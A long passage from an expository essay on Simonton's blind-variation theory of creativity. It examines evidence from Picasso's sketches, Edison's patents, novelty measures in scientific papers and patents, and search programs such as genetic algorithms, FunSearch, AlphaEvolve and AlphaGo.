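This looks like what the theory predicts, but the participants judged how closely each drawing resembled the finished painting, which is not quite the same as how useful it was. If Picasso's plans changed, a drawing could have suited his plan that day and still look like a step away from the finished painting. Gabora adds that resemblance depends on which features a person considers important, and she doubts that other people's judgements would match Picasso's own.

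Weisberg and Richard Hass objected, as Gabora did, that Picasso was working on several parts of the painting at once. Suppose his drawings of the horse improve from 2 to 6 to 8 on some scale, and his drawings of the mother from 1 to 5 to 9. If he draws two horses, a mother, another horse and two more mothers, the scores in order are 2, 6, 1, 8, 5 and 9, which go up and down even though each figure got better every time he drew it. Judging each figure separately would solve this, but it would leave fewer drawings in each sequence.

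Weisberg disagrees with Simonton about how creative people think, as well as about method. He holds that they think in the same way as everyone else, and that using what they know, working out what is wrong with an attempt and changing it can explain even the greatest works. In 2004 he had argued from the same sketches that Picasso worked in an orderly way, settling the overall composition early and then developing the figures. Picasso also had earlier work to draw on, such as his etching *Minotauromachy* (1935), which already contains a bull-headed man, a wounded horse, a girl holding up a light and a man on a ladder. In 2011 Rodica Damian and Simonton published a study of the etching's influence on *Guernica*.

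In a 2022 article, Simonton lists ordinary thinking among 19 mechanisms that researchers have proposed for producing blind variations, along with daydreaming, remote association and systematic search. He says that his differences with Weisberg have narrowed. They have, partly because the theory now allows for so many ways of working. It fits orderly work on a settled composition as well as it fits wild experimentation, provided Picasso didn't know how useful each drawing would be, and we can't tell from the sketches alone whether he knew.

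In 2008, the psychologist Charlotte Doyle examined the changing composition as well as the figures, and included drawings for Picasso's first plan for the mural, a scene in an artist's studio. She too found erratic progress and backtracking. The figures in *Guernica* are nothing like those in the studio scene, but she argued that Picasso returned to the scene's composition and theme after a chance event, the bombing, turned his thoughts in a new direction. A study that begins with the first sketch made after the bombing would miss this return.

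Doyle also found Picasso using his expertise throughout. She argued that expertise is no less important when an artist doesn't know how a work will turn out, and that the words "Darwinian" and "blind" obscure this. Simonton has since dropped "Darwinian" but kept "blind", and says that BVSR is about how people go beyond their expertise. It is hard to tell where Picasso went beyond his, because even the drawings he abandoned relied on a lifetime of skill.

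In *Why the Creative Process is Not Darwinian*, a commentary that first appeared in 2007, Gabora (2013) doubts that sketches reveal much about thought. She calls a sketch "a ripple made by the tip of an iceberg". Simonton replied that the tip is enough to show which way an iceberg is going. She answered in 2011 that the tip reveals nothing about the iceberg's shape or what is happening inside it. For instance, the mother in Picasso's finished painting may look more like the one in an early sketch than like a later sketch of her on a ladder. The sketches would then look like backtracking, even if Picasso had to draw the ladder to arrive at the final version.

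The sketches can neither rule out nor support Gabora's account, which would fit a smooth sequence of drawings as well as an uneven one.

She also pointed out that Darwin's theory gives no reason to expect erratic progress. Organisms have many safeguards against sudden large changes, such as enzymes that correct copying errors in DNA. This was a strong objection to the 2007 study, which Simonton presented as support for a Darwinian view. The objection doesn't apply to the revised theory, which bases its prediction of erratic progress on the creator's ignorance.

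### Edison's patents and filaments

Thomas Edison left a much longer record, with 1,093 patents over a career of 64 years. In a 2015 study, Simonton sorted all of them into eight subject areas, such as electric light, batteries, mining and cement, and counted them by Edison's age. He then compared the totals with the curve predicted by a mathematical model of creative careers. He was testing whether Edison's creativity involved blind variation and selective retention, and whether a "network of enterprises" (several projects under way at once) made Edison more productive. He reports considerable support for both ideas.

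The second hypothesis is plausible and has little to do with blindness. In Scientific American's *Why Creativity Is a Numbers Game*, Simonton says that Edison "always had somewhere to channel his efforts" when one project stalled. The article also suggests moving between projects may have led him to consider options he would otherwise have ignored.

Patents are weak evidence for the first hypothesis. A granted patent has already passed Edison's own tests and then an examiner's, so it is an idea that survived selection. Simonton later made the same objection to using finished works as tests of Campbell's theory. Rejected applications are slightly better evidence of Edison's failures, although examiners also reject good ideas that somebody else had first. They turned down about a third of his applications, which would mean roughly 550 out of some 1,640.

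Simonton stresses that Edison could not avoid even catastrophic failures. In the 1890s, after more than twenty years as an inventor, Edison lost a fortune on a New Jersey plant that crushed low-grade iron ore and extracted the iron with magnets. The machinery worked, but miners in Minnesota had found richer and much cheaper ore. His failure to foresee the price of ore is weak evidence of how well he could predict whether a machine would work.

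Edison's search for a light-bulb filament is a better test, because his laboratory notebooks record individual trials. In its description of a book based on the notebooks, Apress points out that Edison wrote them before he knew the outcome, so hindsight could not have influenced them. They contain many false starts and wrong directions.

Edison nevertheless began with a good deal of knowledge. According to American Heritage's *Edison and His Team Create Light Bulb*, inventors had been trying to make such lamps since 1820, mostly with platinum wire. The British scientist Joseph Swan patented a lamp with a carbonized paper filament in 1860, and by the late 1870s he was getting excellent results with carbonized cotton thread.

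Edison could also work out some of what he needed from physics. A 100-watt lamp draws 10 amperes at 10 volts but only 1 ampere at 100 volts. The heat lost in the supply wires depends on the square of the current, so the second lamp causes a hundredth of the loss in the same wires, and Edison could use thinner, cheaper copper. But its filament needs a hundred times the resistance. He could calculate what properties the filament should have, but he had to try hundreds of materials to find one that had them and also lasted.

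*New Light on Edison's Light*, published in Invention & Technology, concludes from the Edison records that invention is neither haphazard tinkering nor a mechanical application of science. This fits a partly blind search, in which knowledge ruled out most possibilities and testing decided among the rest. It also fits the view of Weisberg, who would describe the same work as expertise followed by ordinary trial and error. Weisberg commented on Simonton's study, as did Gabora in *Probing the Mind Behind the (Literal and Figurative) Lightbulb* (2014). In his reply, Simonton defended superfluity and backtracking against Gabora and addressed expertise and ordinary thought in response to Weisberg.

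### Galileo's telescope

In a 2012 study, Simonton read biography and history closely for foresight, insight, oversight and hindsight in Galileo's astronomy. He concluded that Galileo was far less sighted than most later accounts suggest. People who know how a discovery turned out notice the steps that led to it and pass over the mistakes, and Galileo made many. For example, he took Saturn's rings for two companion bodies and was baffled when they disappeared two years later.

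Galileo had to build an expertise that did not yet exist, with some help from his training in art. Simonton adds the case of Antonie van Leeuwenhoek, who created microscopic biology in a similar way, to suggest that Galileo was not unique. Experts of the day were sceptical of both men. However, both used new instruments to see things nobody had seen before, and existing expertise is bound to be least useful in such cases. The two examples show that blind search can matter a great deal in science, but not how often it does.

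Galileo's discovery of Jupiter's moons looks more guided. *What Does Galileo's Discovery of Jupiter's Moons Tell Us About the Process* reconstructs his reasoning from his own report. At first he took the points of light near Jupiter for fixed stars. When their positions didn't fit, he considered whether astronomers had made a mistake, and rejected that too. He then proposed that they were moons, and further observations agreed. A blind search might also fail twice before succeeding, but Galileo formed each new hypothesis in response to what had gone wrong with the last.

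The philosopher Paul Thagard also used Galileo against BVSR. He argued that if Galileo's ideas were blind, a nonsensical thought should have been as likely to occur to him as his discovery. *From Something Old to Something New* answers that blindness in Simonton's sense does not require all ideas to be equally probable, and that Thagard leaves out selection. Both points are correct, but they don't explain why Galileo had so many more sensible ideas than nonsensical ones. His knowledge was presumably part of the reason.

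### Experiments and brain scans

Eugene Malthouse, Yifan Liang, Sophie Russell and Thomas Hills reported in 2022 that exposing people to randomness did not make them more creative. Simonton objects that BVSR does not require randomness. He is right, and the experiment counts against his older theory more than his current one. It also doesn't show whether people can foresee which of their own ideas will work, which is a different question from whether a random stimulus helps them.

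He adds that people can easily dismiss random stimuli as random without changing how they think. He thinks they benefit instead from a "diversifying experience", an unusual event that they take part in themselves. He, Simone Ritter and colleagues tested this in 2012. In one experiment, participants experienced strange events in virtual reality, and in another they encountered events that violated their normal expectations. Those who took an active part showed more flexible thinking than people who only watched or who had normal experiences. This may explain how people develop more varied ideas. But the experiments did not measure how well participants could foresee the value of those ideas, so they don't test blindness either.

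In 2015, Rex Jung and colleagues asked 246 people to come up with as many ideas as possible in a task, and had three judges rate the creativity of the answers. People who gave more answers tended to get higher creativity ratings, with a correlation of .73. The researchers also linked creativity to the thickness of the cortex in particular regions, including the left frontal pole.

The correlation agrees with a law of Campbell's that the chance of a productive innovation rises with "the heterogeneity and volume of trials", quoted in *The structure of creative cognition in the human brain*, an earlier review by Jung and others. But someone with excellent foresight could also produce many good ideas, and we can't tell from the thickness of a person's cortex whether they knew an idea was good when they had it.

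Researchers also record the order in which ideas occur in laboratory tasks. Roger Beaty and Paul Silvia found in 2012 that when people spent ten minutes thinking of uses for a familiar object, their later ideas were more creative than their earlier ones. This result can be consistent with Simonton's prediction that ideas don't steadily become more useful, because he treats later ideas as more original. Their creativity could therefore rise while their usefulness stayed the same. To test the prediction, researchers would have to rate usefulness separately.

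An experiment with drawings comes closer to providing the comparison that case studies lack. Artists had judged ten of 20 finished drawings highly creative and the other ten less so. Artists and non-artists rated the quality of each drawing at successive stages. Quality rose less steeply for the more creative drawings, which suggests that they developed less predictably. But quality may also rise slowly because a drawing was good from the start, and the difference disappeared when non-artists, rather than artists, chose which drawings were more creative.

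### Missing records and guided revision

The cases that researchers can study are a biased sample, because poets who write many drafts leave more evidence of their process than those who get a poem right at once. A poem written in one attempt leaves a single sheet that looks like a fair copy. Researchers who choose creators because many of their drafts survive will therefore find a lot of superfluity. Simonton also expects BVSR to matter more in the arts than in the physical sciences, so Picasso was a favourable case for the theory.

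Creators' own accounts of their work cannot replace sketches and drafts as evidence. Simonton notes that the surviving evidence contradicts Samuel Taylor Coleridge's claim to have composed *Kubla Khan* whole in an opium dream. He contrasts that poem with *One Art*, for which Elizabeth Bishop left more than a dozen heavily marked drafts. Words and whole lines come and go across the drafts, and even the form of the poem changes, a process Simonton calls "Pure BVSR".

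Guided revision could equally produce the many rejected lines, uneven progress and returns to earlier versions that Simonton expects from a blind search. A poet who sees that a line is too sentimental and replaces it with a drier one is correcting a particular fault. She may overdo the correction and restore some of the old line, or improve the rhythm at the expense of the sense. Gabora makes a similar point about work with several aims, where a change that helps with one can hurt another.

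The theory is also hard to refute because some thoughts never reach paper. If a poet wrote a masterpiece in one draft, Simonton could say that she had tried and rejected other lines in her head, since he counts mental tests as selection. His condition for refuting the theory is clear in principle but hard to apply to historical records.

Researchers could learn more by asking creators to rate each attempt before testing it. If the ideas an engineer rates highest usually turn out to be the best, she has some foresight, no matter how many failures her notebook records. She is working blind if her ratings are unrelated to the results, even if her first idea succeeds.

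## Unusual combinations in scientific papers and patents

Simonton's career model assumes that new ideas are combinations of old ones. Researchers can use papers and patents to study how unusual these combinations are and which succeed, because reference lists and technology codes give some idea of what each one combines. There are tens of millions of papers and patents, while sketches and notebooks document only a few creators.

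Simonton's slides *Scientific Creativity* give several famous examples. Newton joined Galileo's mechanics to Kepler's astronomy, Darwin applied Malthus's account of population growth to evolution, and Edison combined his telegraph and microphone inventions into a machine that recorded sound.

### Remote associations

Mednick's 1962 theory predicts that "the more mutually remote the elements of the new combination, the more creative" the result (quoted in the article version of *Scientific Creativity*). He thought that people differ in how their associations are arranged. When they hear the word "table", people with a "steep" hierarchy think of "chair" and not much else. People with a "flat" hierarchy have half a dozen or more associations, which are weaker and more similar in strength.

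A flat hierarchy makes it more likely that two separate trains of thought will reach the same association. Suppose two ideas share one useful association. If a person with a steep hierarchy has a 2 per cent chance of reaching it from either idea, the chance of reaching it from both is .02 × .02, or 1 in 2,500. If a person with a flatter hierarchy has a 10 per cent chance from each, the chance is 1 in 100. People taking Mednick's test have to find links of this kind, such as "cheese" for "rat", "blue" and "cottage".

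Simonton treats the strength of an association as its initial probability, p. He considers remote association blind because each association comes to mind before the person knows whether it will connect with the others. By contrast, "dog", "cat" and "parakeet" lead straight to "pet", so their link to it is not remote.

Mathias Benedek and Aljoscha Neubauer tested Mednick's explanation in 2013 by asking people to associate freely. More creative people gave more uncommon associations because they produced more associations overall. Their associative hierarchies were no flatter than other people's, which is evidence against Mednick's account of why people differ in creativity. The results do fit Simonton's view that people find good ideas by having many.

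### The combinatorial explosion

Even a fairly small number of concepts can be combined in very many ways. A person with 1,000 concepts can form 499,500 pairs (1,000 × 999 / 2). The table shows how long it would take to consider every combination at one a second for 16 hours a day.

| Concepts combined | Number of combinations | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 499,500 | 9 days |
| 3 | 166,167,000 | 8 years |
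| 4 | about 41 billion | nearly 2,000 years |

This growth is called the combinatorial explosion, and it seems to rule out blind search as an explanation of how people have good ideas. Simonton's *Publications 2020-2029* lists a 2024 chapter called "Combinatorial Creativity and Its Constraints: Why the combinatorial explosion threatens not". The title suggests that his answer is constraints, and his other writings describe several. Experts never consider most combinations they know won't work, so a modern chemist does not try to explain a reaction with phlogiston, the substance chemists once thought burning things released. Scientists also take most of their material from their own field. Unlike Picasso, who could paint anything he liked, Einstein seldom had reason to put ideas from outside physics into his theories.

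Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon gave a similar answer in 1958, describing creative thinking as a kind of problem solving. According to *From Something Old to Something New*, they held that people use rules of thumb to narrow the search enough to find an acceptable solution in the time they have. One such rule was to try something counter-intuitive when the usual methods fail.

Constraints can greatly shrink the search. If only 50 of the 1,000 concepts are relevant to a problem, the number of triples falls from 166 million to 19,600, and testing one a second would take the person about five and a half hours instead of eight years. But most of the narrowing then comes from knowing which concepts are relevant, as critics such as Sternberg would expect. The person may still have no idea which of the 19,600 triples will work, but testing explains less of their success.

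The number of combinations also matters less than it seems, because nobody has to try them all. If one triple in 10,000 is useful, there are more than 16,000 useful triples, and a random search will find one after about 10,000 attempts on average. The search is hopeless only if useful combinations are much rarer than that. Nobody knows how rare they are, and their rarity probably varies a great deal between problems.

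### Two hundred discoveries and inventions

In 2012, Thagard tested whether important ideas are combinations. He took 100 discoveries and 100 inventions from popular lists of the greatest of all time and identified the mental representations that had come together in each. He also classified them in other ways, such as by whether they were verbal or visual. *Scientific Creativity* reports that all 200 were combinations. Chance played a significant part in about a quarter of the discoveries.

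Thagard found that all 200 successes were combinations, but he did not compare them with failures. The phlogiston theory also combined burning with the release of a substance, and a typical design for a perpetual motion machine combines a wheel with weights. If bad ideas are also combinations, being a combination does not explain why the good ones succeeded. The figure for chance is more informative because it could have been higher or lower.

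In Thagard's theory, "combination" covers almost everything the mind does. He treats creative combination as one case of the "binding problem", which is how the brain joins separate features into a single representation. *From Something Old to Something New* illustrates this with his example of a monkey that recognizes a banana by binding yellow, long and round. If recognizing a banana takes the same kind of operation as discovering gravity, then combination alone doesn't explain what makes the discovery creative.

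A list of elements also leaves out how they fit together. A houseboat and a boathouse have the same two elements but are different things. Thagard and Terrence Stewart proposed that the brain combines patterns of activity by convolution, a mathematical operation that gives the same result whichever pattern comes first. Convolution alone therefore can't distinguish a houseboat from a boathouse, and some philosophers have argued that the theory needs other operations too.

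The word "combination" can be informative when it has a narrower meaning. A washing machine with a built-in dryer combines two machines that people used to buy separately, but most household appliances don't. In the broader sense, any new idea that uses something its creator already knew is a combination. The psychologist Thomas Ward accepted that all ideas depend on stored information, but only in "a trivial sense".

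*From Something Old to Something New* rejects even this broad version of the claim that new ideas are combinations of old ones. Drawing on William James and John Dewey, it argues that thought does not begin with ideas stored in the head. But it also admits that reviving old psychology to solve a current problem looks like combining old ideas to get a new one, which shows how hard it is to find a counterexample. To test the claim, researchers have to choose the elements before they look at the results. The large studies of papers and patents do this by counting journals or technology codes.

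### How researchers score an unusual pair

The best-known measure comes from a 2013 study by Brian Uzzi and colleagues, who analysed 17.9 million papers. For each pair of journals in a paper's reference list, they tested whether papers cited the two together more or less often than chance would predict.

Suppose a database contains 100,000 papers, of which 2,000 cite a genetics journal and 1,000 cite a journal of materials science. If citing one made no difference to citing the other, about 100,000 × .02 × .01 = 20 papers would cite both. Chance would make this number vary by about √20, or 4.5. If only two papers cite both, the pair's score is

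z = (observed − expected) / typical variation = (2 − 20) / 4.5 = −4

A negative score means the pair is rarer than expected by chance. If 100 papers cited both journals, the score would be about 18 and the pair would be highly conventional. Uzzi and colleagues estimated the expected number and its variation by shuffling the citations among papers many times while keeping each paper's number of references the same.

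They then calculated two numbers for each paper, the median and the 10th percentile of its journal-pair scores. For example, a paper that cites four genetics journals and one materials journal has ten pairs, which might score −4, −2, 3, 8, 15, 20, 30, 40, 55 and 70. The median is 17.5, so the paper draws mostly on familiar combinations. The 10th percentile is below zero, so the paper also has an unusual element.

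A very negative z-score reflects both how unusual a pair is and how much evidence there is that it is unusual. If the database were ten times larger and all counts grew in proportion, the expected number would be 200, the observed number would be 20 and the score would be about −13. The pair would be no rarer relative to chance, but its score would be three times as extreme.

### Unusual papers and their citations

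Uzzi and colleagues counted a paper as a hit if, eight years after publication, it was among the 5 per cent most cited papers from its year. The table shows the percentage of papers in each group that were hits.

| | With an unusual element | Without one |
|---|---|---|
| More conventional median | 9.1 | 5.8 |
| Less conventional median | 5.3 | 2.1 |

Papers that combined a conventional basis with an unusual element had the highest hit rate, nearly twice the average. The results only partly support Mednick. Papers with an unusual element were more likely to be hits, but so were papers with a conventional median, and that association was slightly stronger. This makes sense if a paper contains many ideas, because it can then be mostly routine and still include a creative one. *Scientific Creativity* points out that much of a scientific article is "boilerplate", such as standard methods and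 expected references, which a graduate student could put together without supervision.

Most of the journal pairs that scientists cited were also much more common than chance would predict, so their combinations were far from random. This supports Gabora's (2013) objection to treating creative thought as random combination. It does not contradict Simonton's current theory, because a scientist can keep to familiar journals and still not know which idea will work.

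In 2017 Jian Wang, Reinhilde Veugelers and Paula Stephan used a stricter measure on papers published in 2001. They looked for pairs of journals that no earlier paper had cited together, and gave more weight to pairs from very different parts of science. About one paper in nine cited a new pair. The most novel papers were more likely to be among the top 1 per cent by citations after 15 years. But their citations varied more, and over the first three years they were less likely to be highly cited. They also tended to appear in less prestigious journals.

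Gregor Mendel's laws of heredity and Karl Jansky's discovery of radio waves from the centre of the Milky Way are well-known cases of such delays. Mendel's laws went unrecognized for more than a third of a century. Jansky, an engineer at Bell Telephone Laboratories, made his discovery while working on an antenna. He wanted to pursue it, but his superiors thought it had little to do with transatlantic telephone calls, and others went on to develop radio astronomy. If Wang and colleagues had stopped counting citations after three years, they would have reached nearly the opposite conclusion about how well unusual papers do.

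But journals are a crude substitute for ideas. A biologist who cites a statistics journal for a standard test, for example, makes an unusual pair even if the paper's idea is ordinary. In 2020 Magda Fontana and colleagues tested both measures on 230,854 physics papers. They found that the measure of atypical pairs largely overlapped with measures of how interdisciplinary a paper was, and that the measure of first-time pairs did not reliably distinguish novel papers from others.

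More recent work looks for new ideas in the text of papers. In a 2025 article, Arts, Melluso and Veugelers identified words, phrases and combinations of words that had not appeared in earlier papers. They checked their measures on papers that led to Nobel prizes, which should contain new ideas, and on literature reviews, which usually should not. The text measures distinguished these groups better than traditional citation measures did. Papers with new ideas were also more likely to be highly cited, both by other papers and by patents. However, a new phrase might only rename an existing idea.

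### New combinations in patents

Patents provide a separate test, because examiners label each one with codes for the technologies it involves. Hyejin Youn and colleagues studied US patents from 1790 to 2010 and reported in 2015 that about three quarters had at least two codes. Roughly 60 per cent of patents introduced a combination of codes that no earlier patent had, and this share stayed steady even as new codes became much rarer. Inventors now depend mostly on new combinations of existing technologies.

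The 40 per cent may be the more surprising figure. The patent office had more than 100,000 codes, which can form about 5 billion pairs, and it had granted fewer than 8 million patents. If inventors had combined technologies at random, almost every patent with two or more codes would have introduced a new combination. Even allowing for patents with only one code, inventors reused known combinations far more often than random combination would produce.

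New combinations are also riskier. Lee Fleming found in 2001 that patents with unfamiliar combinations were less useful on average, judging by later citations, but their usefulness varied more, with more failures and more breakthroughs. Simonton would expect roughly this when people go beyond what they know. The wider variation shows that outsiders would struggle to predict which of these inventions will succeed. The inventors may have struggled too, but the patents don't record what they expected.

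### Missing failures

Researchers can only count combinations that somebody published or patented, which can make unusual ideas look better than they are. Suppose scientists have 100 unusual ideas and 100 conventional ones, and five of each would become hits. Because they are warier of the unusual ideas, they publish only 40 of them but 80 of the conventional ones, including all the hits in both cases. The hit rate is then 12.5 per cent for unusual papers and 6.25 per cent for conventional ones, a twofold difference that comes entirely from how scientists chose what to publish.

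In 2022, Misha Teplitskiy and colleagues examined one stage of this selection, journal review, using data on both rejected and accepted manuscripts. They scored 20,538 submissions to two biology journals and 6,785 to 47 physics journals in much the same way as Uzzi's group. The fifth of manuscripts with the most unusual pairs were 6.5 percentage points more likely to be accepted than the fifth with the least unusual. The difference between the most and least conventional fifths was 16.3 points. Editors at these journals evidently didn't hold unusual papers to a higher standard, so the advantage probably doesn't come from journal review.

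Some selection happens before submission. In a 2016 study by Kevin Boudreau and colleagues, 142 researchers assessed 15 proposals for medical research and gave lower scores to the highly novel ones. Scientists also abandon ideas before they tell anyone about them. A list of submissions leaves out the ideas dropped at these earlier stages, so we still don't know what share of unusual combinations fail.

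### Citations, usefulness and foresight

A citation shows that someone had a reason to mention a paper, but not necessarily that its idea worked. A paper that joins two fields can also attract citations from both, so a larger audience could explain part of its success. Simonton's u is also the creator's own judgement, not other people's. Wang and colleagues counted citations over a longer period, which deals with delayed citations but not with these other problems. Arts and colleagues included citations from patents, which are a little closer to practical use.

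None of these studies measured what scientists knew beforehand, which matters most for deciding whether their ideas were blind. In a 2023 study of tens of millions of papers and patents, Feng Shi and James Evans used a statistical model to predict which keywords or journals would appear together. They called a combination surprising if the model gave it a low probability, and found that surprising combinations were more likely to be among the most cited 10 per cent. Because their measure is based on earlier work in the field, it is closer to Simonton's originality than to his surprise, which depends on how well the creator knew that the idea would work.

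The difference matters because Shi and Evans found that surprising work came most often from scientists in one field who published solutions to problems in a distant one. *Scientific Creativity* says that scientific combinations are more often "expertise-driven hunches" than "random whims", and an outsider may have more than a hunch. Suppose a statistician recognizes a biologist's problem as one she routinely solves. Her method is the first thing she thinks of (p = .8), it works well (u = .9) and she is almost certain that it will (v = .9). By Simonton's formula, the creativity of her idea is .2 × .9 × .1, or about .02. But the biologists have never seen the method, so her paper could easily rank among the most surprising of the year in a database.

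## Computer programs that generate candidates and test them

A programmer can find out what information a search program used to produce each candidate, whereas papers and patents don't record what their authors expected. This makes it easier to see which part of a program's search is blind. The best-known programs that search by variation and selection are genetic algorithms, which the computer scientist John Holland developed in the 1960s and 1970s.

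### One round of a genetic algorithm

Suppose a hiker can carry 10 kg and wants the most useful pack.

| Item | Weight | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Tent | 4 kg | 7 |
| Stove | 3 kg | 4 |
| Food | 3 kg | 6 |
| Camera | 2 kg | 2 |
| Rope | 5 kg | 5 |

The program writes each pack as five digits in the order of the table, with 1 for an item the hiker takes and 0 for one left behind. A pack scores the sum of its points, or zero if it is too heavy. The program starts with four random packs: 10001 (tent and rope, 12 points), 10010 (tent and camera, 9), 00110 (food and camera, 8) and 01010 (stove and camera, 6). One round has four steps:

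1. The program draws two parents at random, giving higher scores better odds. On the first draw, 10001 has a 12 in 35 chance and 01010 has 6 in 35. Suppose it draws 10001 and 00110.
2. In crossover, it cuts both strings at a random place and swaps the ends. A cut after the second digit gives 10110 and 00001.
3. In mutation, it flips each digit with a small probability. Suppose it flips the third digit of the second child, which adds food and gives 00101.
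4. It scores the children, which get 15 and 11, and keeps the best four of the six packs. Their average score is 11.75, up from 8.75.

The program repeats this for many rounds. It could simply check all 32 packs here, but with 100 items there would be about 10³⁰.

The cut and the flips are blind, because the program makes them without regard to their effect on the score. If it had flipped the second digit of the better child, it would have added the stove and made the pack too heavy. Even this simple program is partly guided, though, because it makes the children from parents that scored well in earlier tests. Wherever it cuts this pair of parents, the two children average 10 points before mutation, while a pack drawn at random from all 32 averages 6.3.

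The program can also get stuck. The best possible pack is the tent, stove and food, which scores 17, but none of the four survivors contains the stove, so only a mutation can bring it back. Adding the stove to the leading pack makes that pack too heavy, and removing only the camera lowers the score to 13. Starting from that pack, the program has to make both changes at once or keep a worse pack for a while.

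### What the programs prove

Simonton calls genetic algorithms "strikingly successful in genuine problem solving" and treats them as a "proof of concept" for BVSR, although Campbell's work did not inspire them. The algorithms work by combination, and their variations are usually blind because they are random. In one well-known success, an evolutionary program designed a small antenna, shaped like a bent paper clip, that NASA flew on three satellites in 2006. An engineer would have been unlikely to draw it.

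Such results show that generating candidates without knowing which will work, and then testing them, can produce something useful. They don't show that people think this way, or how much of the success is due to the programmers, who decided how to describe an antenna in numbers and what counted as a good one.

The No Free Lunch theorems, which David Wolpert and William Macready published in 1997, bear on that question. Under these theorems, all search methods do equally well when averaged over all possible problems, provided they never test the same candidate twice. Suppose there are three candidates and each either works or doesn't, so there are eight possible problems. The first candidate works in four of them. In the other four, the second candidate works in two and so does the third, so a program that has tried the first and failed has no reason to prefer either of the others.

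Simonton concludes that no method of producing ideas always works, and that creators should use whatever works. They may have to search blindly among methods as well as ideas, which he calls "meta-BVSR". For example, someone who has tried several analogies without success might switch to means-end analysis, which looks for steps that bring the goal closer. They might then give up and daydream, and find the missing analogy that way.

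The theorems also complicate the proof of concept, because they imply that a method can beat random guessing only if it suits the problem. They don't imply that methods are equally good on the problems people care about, since most of the possible problems they average over have no pattern. A genetic algorithm suits problems in which parts of good solutions tend to form other good solutions when recombined. A programmer who chooses it for such a problem, and describes the candidates so that crossover keeps useful parts together, has already supplied some knowledge of where to look.

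### Rewarding difference instead of progress

Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley developed novelty search to deal with searches that get stuck. In their best-known experiment, from 2011, a program evolved controllers for simulated robots in a maze. In a maze with dead ends, the obvious scoring method, which measures how close a robot ends up to the exit, rewards robots for driving into the dead end nearest the exit and staying there.

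Novelty search scores a robot by the average distance between the place where it stopped and the nearest places where other robots stopped, regardless of how close it came to the exit. If the nearest three are 1, 2 and 3 metres away, the robot scores 2. Robots that stop far from the others have more offspring, so the population spreads through the maze until one of them happens to reach the exit. In the harder of two mazes, a robot reached the exit in 39 of 40 runs with novelty search, and in 3 when robots were rewarded for getting close to the exit.

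The maze's walls limited how many ways robots could behave differently. When Lehman and Stanley opened the outer wall, novelty search lost most of its advantage because robots could keep producing new behaviors by wandering into empty space.

Novelty search still generates and selects candidates, but until a robot finds the exit, it selects for something close to originality and ignores utility. This fits poorly with Simonton's formula, which gives a useless idea zero creativity however much it helps later. A robot that drives away from the exit has no utility when judged by whether it gets out, but its descendants may be the ones that do. Gabora made the same point about Picasso's abandoned sketches, and in novelty search an experimenter can trace the line of descent.

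### Language models as the source of variation

Random mutation works badly on computer code because changing a character at random usually stops a program from running. FunSearch, which Google DeepMind published in 2023, replaced the random changes with proposals from a language model. It kept a store of short programs, showed the model a few of the better ones and asked for another version. An evaluator ran each new program, scored its output and discarded the programs that failed.

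One of the problems FunSearch worked on was finding large "cap sets", collections of points in a grid with no three in a line. (In the card game Set, which is the four-dimensional case, the largest collection of cards without a matching trio has 20 cards.) In eight dimensions, the largest previously known cap set had 496 points, and FunSearch found one with 512 after on the order of a million proposals.

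AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, used stronger models to edit whole files of code. It found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. The previous best was 7 × 7 = 49, from two applications of Volker Strassen's 1969 method, which multiplies two 2 × 2 matrices with 7 multiplications. On more than 50 open mathematical problems, it matched the best known result in about three quarters of cases and improved on it in about a fifth.

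AlphaEvolve's developers reported that it needed thousands of proposals where FunSearch had used millions, and that it benefited from better models where FunSearch had not. The tasks differed, but we would expect these results if the proposals had become better guided. The language model has learned from a great deal of human code which changes tend to make sense. Suppose a random edit improves a program once in a million tries and the model's edit once in ten thousand. The model's knowledge has then removed 99 per cent of the testing. But if the model can't tell which of its proposals will be an improvement, v (prior knowledge of a proposal's usefulness) is close to zero, and the evaluator still has to test them. The proposals are therefore guided in Kronfeldner's sense and also blind in Simonton's.

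More variety does not necessarily improve such a search. In *Interrupting the Loop*, Ono Filho (2026) interrupted language models every few hundred tokens with a sentence on a new subject. On a bin-packing problem, which requires fitting items into as few containers as possible, this produced three to four times as many distinct, working methods, but the best of them was no better than before. Ono Filho also made the models favour less probable words. This roughly doubled the share of four-word sequences that did not occur in one model's training text, but made no detectable difference to the ideas or to the verified search. Randomizing the wording is evidently a poor way to vary the ideas. Other researchers vary what the model knows about the task. In *Blind Variation, Selective Retention*, Xu, Zou and colleagues (2026) added a partly uninformed generating step to a search program called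 SimpleTES.

Search can also be much faster when the evaluator scores partial success instead of only passing or failing each candidate. Someone guessing the code of a lock with four dials needs about 5,000 tries on average if the lock only opens or stays shut. If each dial clicks at the right digit, the person can solve the dials one at a time and needs about 22 tries. FunSearch and AlphaEvolve used scores that rose with partial success. Checking a finished proof is more like trying the lock without clicks, because a single false step makes the proof fail. Selection can then build on near misses only if there is another way to identify them.

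### Move 37

AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's program for the board game Go, made the most famous surprising move by a machine. In March 2016, in its second game against Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, it played move 37 on the fifth line from the edge, where experts rarely play at that stage. Commentators at first suspected a mistake, but AlphaGo won the game and players came to admire the move.

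Cade Metz reported in *Wired* that, according to David Silver, the project's lead researcher, AlphaGo estimated a 1 in 10,000 chance that a human player would choose the move. People often cite the figure without saying that it refers to a human player's choice, not AlphaGo's. One of the program's networks had learned from human games to predict the next move, and the search used such predictions to choose which moves to examine first.

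The search scored each move by adding a bonus to a measure of how well the move had turned out in simulated play. The bonus was proportional to the move's predicted probability divided by one more than the number of times the program had already examined it. An unexamined move with a probability of .0001 gets the same bonus as a move with a probability of .1 that the program has examined 999 times. The search examines unlikely moves later, but it will reach them if it runs long enough.

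In Simonton's terms, p was about .0001 when the search began. We can only guess his other two numbers. For example, the move's utility might have been .9, and the program's knowledge of that utility might have risen from .1 to .9 as it simulated the rest of the game.

| | p | u | v | Creativity | Sightedness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the search | .0001 | .9 | .1 | .81 | below .01 |
| After the search | 1 | .9 | .9 | 0 | .81 |

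After the search p is 1, because the program always plays the move its search favours. The same move is therefore highly creative by one row and routine by the other. Simonton expects this reversal and describes it for Archimedes, whose discovery became perfectly sighted once he had confirmed it. He would use the first row, since he defines p and v by their starting values. The case for blindness is also strongest in that row, though v was probably not near zero even before the search, because AlphaGo had another network, trained on self-play games, that could evaluate a position without searching ahead.

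Metz reported the same 1 in 10,000 odds for the move that turned the fourth game around for Lee. AlphaGo had not prepared for it and lost. Both moves were hard to foresee because their p was low, and only further play could show that they were good.

### Mathematics in 2026

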